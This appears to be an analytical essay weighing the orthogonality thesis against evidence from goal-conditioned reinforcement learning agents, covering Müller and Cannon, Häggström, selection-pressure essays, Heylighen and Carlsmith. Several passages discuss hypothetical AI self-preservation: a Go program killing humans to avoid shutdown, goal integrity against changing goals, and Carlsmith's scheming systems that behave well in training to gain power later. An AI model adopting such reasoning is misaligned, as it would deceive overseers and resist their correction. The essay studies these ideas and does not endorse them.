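The input is also only part of a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a compact code, such as the number 5, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The code gets its meaning from both the function and the policy. If a programmer changes the rewards so that a robot given the input 5 is rewarded for reaching cell 1, then after training the robot will go to cell 1 when given that input.

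Deleting the goal input answers most of this objection. The robot that computes 5 − s no longer receives a request, and nobody can send it to another cell without changing its weights. It behaves exactly like a robot that trained only for cell 5 and learned the same rule. If the robot trained only for cell 5 has that cell as its goal, it is hard to see why the other robot doesn't.

A skeptic can still argue that neither robot has a final goal, since neither values anything. In psychology, according to the survey, goals are mental representations of future possibilities, and only living things that form such representations have them. On that definition, the inference supports only the weaker conclusion that skill doesn't determine which outcome an agent brings about. This is probably enough for Bostrom's purposes, since he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have genuine intentions,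 as Müller and Cannon (2021) note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

### A narrow range of goals in a shared world

Designers choose which goals these agents can accept, and they choose goals that suit the agents. In most experiments, the goals are places to reach or objects to move. An agent's ability to pursue any of these goals doesn't show that an agent could have a very different kind of goal, such as counting sand for a lifetime.

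With successor features, an engineer can make a food-seeking agent avoid food by changing one weight. Jin and colleagues' agent can plan almost optimally for any reward function, even a pointless one that rewards being in cell 2 on odd steps and cell 3 on even steps. For small finite worlds, this comes close to proving that a competent agent can have any goal that a reward function can express.

Arbital makes a similar point with idealized agents. There are formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and can pursue any given goal, if they have enormous computing power. These formulas refute any claim that every possible mind must end up with one particular goal. They don't settle whether real agents, which are much smaller than the world they live in, can also pursue any goal.

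Another objection is that an agent may be equally skilled at different goals because the tasks overlap. When a robot arm gets a new target, everything it has learned about friction still applies. An agent that is superb at Go has no such advantage in medicine. The inference would then apply only to goals that draw on the same knowledge.

This is a fair limit on the evidence, but any large body of knowledge is useful for many goals, including opposite ones. A doctor who knows which doses of a drug cure patients also knows which doses kill them. A Go player could use the same skill to win, to lose narrowly, or to make the game last as long as possible. An agent that is good at both Go and medicine needs two bodies of knowledge, which takes more training, but neither determines what the agent will use it for.

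*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* replaces the philosophical question with the narrower, more practical one of whether it is realistic to create a general intelligence with a given goal. Researchers have trained many systems on narrow goals, such as folding proteins or playing chess, and those systems have had only narrow abilities. The essay treats each case as weak evidence that a narrow training signal can't produce general ability.

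Goal-conditioned agents suggest a way round this problem. A designer can train one agent on many goals and then fix its goal input at a single one, so a narrow goal doesn't require narrow training. Liu and colleagues' contrastive agent fits this pattern, since its policy did worse when it trained only on the one hard goal that mattered. General skill may well require broad training, but the designer can still give the finished agent as narrow a goal as they like.

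### An agent that can think about its goal

A robot arm can't ask whether its target is worth reaching, but a much more intelligent agent might, and might then change its mind. Müller and Cannon base their objection on this difference. They accept the orthogonality thesis only for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. They contrast this with *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to reflect on goals.

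Müller and Cannon criticize a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, because an agent has to step outside its task and see the wider situation to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, so the two premises can't be used together to support the conclusion.

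Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter. They also imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The same writers don't expect it to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

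Goal-conditioned agents fall on the instrumental side of this distinction. A policy π(a | s, g) uses g to choose actions and has no step that evaluates g. On Müller and Cannon's account, the inference therefore supports only a claim they already accept.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that all intelligence is instrumental. The central argument is that an agent would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. An AI that maximizes paperclips, for example, would decide whether to switch to protecting ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each choice would produce. If keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it would keep its goal. Writers on AI risk call this tendency *goal integrity*.

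Häggström gives some exceptions. In one, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues describe similar situations, but treat them as counterexamples only to the claim that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment.

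Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. A superintelligent Go program could consider the idea that keeping the promise is better, but it would reject it as false.

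The dispute then depends on whether "better" has a meaning independent of anyone's goal. Moral realists think it does. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an essay that bases its case against the thesis on moral realism, gives about 85 percent odds that realism is true. But realism alone wouldn't refute the thesis, because the agent must also be moved by the moral truth once it knows it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such knowledge motivates by itself. Kant thought greater rationality brings better motives, and Hume denied it.

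Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Bostrom's thesis allows for this, since it requires only that other intelligent agents need not do so. Häggström gives a coherent picture of an agent that doesn't revise its goals. His argument is less useful for predicting what trained agents will do, because it assumes that an agent has one clear goal and judges everything by it, including a change of goal. The maze-solving mouse seems to have had several goals that depended on the situation, and Brown and Young's retrained agents had a mixture of old and new ones. Such agents have no single standard by which to reject a new goal.

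### Which goals survive competition

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but disputes that such a goal would last in agents that improve themselves and compete with one another. According to the essay, goals that increase intelligence have an advantage in these conditions, so the likely end point is the pursuit of more intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips.

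The argument rests on the effort it takes to keep a simple goal. A paperclip maximizer has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, go on valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that pursue capability directly don't have to do any of this. An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since some small disturbance will eventually knock it over.

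A small difference in growth rate can matter if growth compounds. Suppose one agent reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent per period, while its rival spends some of its gains on paperclips and grows by 9.9 percent. The first agent is about 2.5 times as large as the second after 1,000 periods, and about 8,900 times as large after 10,000. But a patient paperclip maximizer could avoid this gap by reinvesting everything now and making its paperclips later. The April essay concedes this, and responds that the real question is whether the agent's motives would survive so much reflection and change.

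Critics of the essay object that the orthogonality thesis is about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build, and they find it obvious that competition favors some goals over others. They also doubt that competition favors intelligence in particular. Ants are very successful, and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. One agent might also win early and suppress all its rivals. The essay treats this last possibility as the crux and argues that keeping control forever would take a great deal of intelligence. That is true, but an agent can use intelligence to keep control without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

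Goal-conditioned agents offer little evidence either way, because their designers supply the goals and the agents don't compete over them. Agents with goals in their weights are a little more informative. The essay argues that means become ends, and the agent that collected more keys than it could use seems to be a small example of this. However, Brown and Young's retrained agents kept much of their first goal. The essay counts stable inherited goals as evidence against its view, though it is concerned with much more capable systems that modify themselves.

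### Values as a guide to what matters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that an agent without values of its own couldn't act intelligently. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than anyone could examine, and the real world offers far more. An agent therefore needs some way to ignore almost all the possibilities. Living things use values to do this. Pain and bitter tastes, for example, direct attention to what matters for survival. Heylighen concludes that separating intelligence from values would leave an agent unable to decide what is relevant, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem.

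A goal-conditioned value function is a partial answer to Heylighen, who allows that an agent can find its way by *hill-climbing*, moving towards whatever nearby option looks best, if it has a way of scoring the options. Q(s, a, g) is such a score, and it depends on the goal. The corridor robot doesn't need to examine every sequence of moves, because it can compare the Q-values of its two moves for the cell it is heading to. An agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but a single network can learn a different sense of relevance for each goal.

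The argument is stronger for unfamiliar goals. Schaul and colleagues' network, for example, did poorly on goals in a room where it had no training goals. An agent with poor scores for a new goal has to fall back on search, where Heylighen's enormous numbers apply. This is a reason to doubt that goals can be separated from competence in practice when the goals are far from the training set, but it doesn't rule out an agent that has learned good scores for a strange goal.

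Heylighen also argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. If a user asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, the model won't propose turning people into paperclips, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. But Heylighen recommends guardrails, because users may ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. A model that needs guardrails must have skills that can serve bad goals as well as good ones, so learning values together with knowledge evidently gives it decent habits without tying its skills to them.

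### A slot for the goal

Some discussions of AI picture a mind as having a "goal slot" and a "goal-achieving engine". Joe Carlsmith examines this picture in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He doubts what he calls the *crystallization hypothesis*, which concerns a system with a hidden goal that already tries as hard as it can to earn reward because it wants to survive training. According to the hypothesis, further training would improve only the engine, since changing the goal would bring no more reward.

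The doubt comes from a thought experiment in which a rich eccentric offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. All that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist is more likely to come to love well-stacked bricks and hate badly stacked ones than to gain great skill and keep the same values. If heuristics, tastes and habits of attention are part of both a person's skills and their values, training can't easily change one without the other.

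A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as a separate input, g, and training adjusts the weights without changing which goals an operator can enter. Fixing the goal and deleting the input removes that separation, and the corridor example shows how further training can then change the policy. Suppose the robot's rule is c − k × s, where s is its cell, c is 5 and k is 1. The robot moves right when the result is positive and left when it is negative. If the dock then moves to cell 1 and training continues, the simplest solution is to lower c to 1 and leave k alone. But in cells 2 to 5, a small change in k affects the result 2 to 5 times as much as the same change in c, so ordinary gradient training mostly changes k.

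Training might end, for example, with c at 4.6 and k at 2.4. The result is then −0.2 in cell 2 and lower still in cells 3 to 5, so the robot always goes left to the dock. An engineer who inspected c, the number that used to hold the destination, would find it still close to 5. Setting c to 4 would not send the robot to cell 4. The result would be 1.6 in cell 1 and −0.8 in cell 2, so the robot would shuttle between those cells. Training has changed the goal by changing the engine, and c no longer controls the destination.

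Carlsmith also reports a point by AI risk researcher Katja Grace. If a system would behave identically in training whether it secretly wanted paperclips or staples, nothing in training preserves either goal, and one could drift into the other. The CoinRun agent was similarly able to learn to go right instead of to reach the coin because its training did not favor one goal over the other.

### Predictors that can imitate any agent

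The *prediction orthogonality thesis*, a 2022 version of the thesis suggested by language models, holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the model's own. For example, a model has to predict bad moves to predict a chess game between beginners, and a better predictor does this better. A model can also continue a speech for or against a policy, depending on how the text begins.

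The claim that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal isn't independent support for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the usual argument for the claim assumes the thesis. The argument is that if agents can have any goal, and a model can predict agents, then the model can simulate agents with any goal. But the claim describes an arrangement that researchers can test, in which one model predicts agents with different goals. Decision Transformer is a predictor of this kind.

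Its record is mixed. Users can often get scores that are common in the recordings, but often can't get ones that are rare or missing. A predictor trained on finite data can imitate the agents it has seen and some combinations of them, which are far fewer than all possible agents.

The thesis also separates the predictor from the agents it simulates. A novelist can write a murderer's plans without wanting to kill anyone, and a predictor likewise has no stake in its characters' goals. This resembles the objection about the taxi driver, except that the text can create the agent as well as instruct it. But if the model controls a website or a robot, the actions are real whether we attribute the goal to the predictor or to the simulated agent.

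### What follows for each version of the thesis

Bostrom's claim and Arbital's weak form of the orthogonality thesis require only that agents combining high intelligence with almost any goal could exist. For small finite worlds, the argument that they could is close to a proof. For larger worlds, goal-conditioned agents provide limited support, because they show that skill doesn't require any particular goal, at least among the kinds of goals researchers have tried. They don't show whether reflection would change an agent's goal, because none of them reflects.

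Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that giving an agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. Folding a goal into a network's constants takes one addition and doesn't reduce the network's skill, which fits the claim. However, the claim also covers continuing to pursue the goal, so it would be false if an agent that modified itself had special trouble keeping a goal such as making paperclips. The networks here don't modify themselves, so they don't test this part.

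In some environments, keeping a certain goal is penalized so heavily that an intelligent agent would give it up, as in Häggström's story of the threatened paperclip maximizer. The claim that any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence in every environment is therefore false, however well goal-conditioned agents perform.

Training changed the corridor robot's goal and its rule together, which supports Garfinkel's doubt about process orthogonality, the claim that goals and capabilities come from independent processes. Changing the goal input g in a finished network is an exception, like putting a minus sign in front of Deep Blue's evaluation function. This works only because the network was already trained on many goals.

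Goal-conditioned policies are evidence that goals can be separated from competence in practice, but only for goals that the network handles well as inputs. This evidence doesn't extend to goals that an agent has learned in its weights, which an operator can't replace by entering a new one.

Jessica Taylor finds the phrase "could in principle" in the orthogonality thesis ambiguous, because an agent might exist, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of intelligence and goal even if some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* separates three claims that people conflate: that strange pairings are possible, that in practice we shouldn't expect a strong relationship between intelligence and goals, and that there is almost no relationship at all. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that there is no relationship or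 only an extremely weak one, though most people in a differently worded poll chose the claim about possibility.

Goal-conditioned agents provide little evidence for the second and third of these claims. In most of the experiments, an agent's goal is independent of its skill only because a program draws the goal at random. Goals outside the laboratory aren't chosen this way. Most developers want AI systems whose goals suit people, which could make such goals common among capable systems even if every other pairing of goal and competence is possible. Bostrom himself suggested that simple goals would be easier to build in, which would also make an intelligent machine's goals depend partly on what is easy to build.
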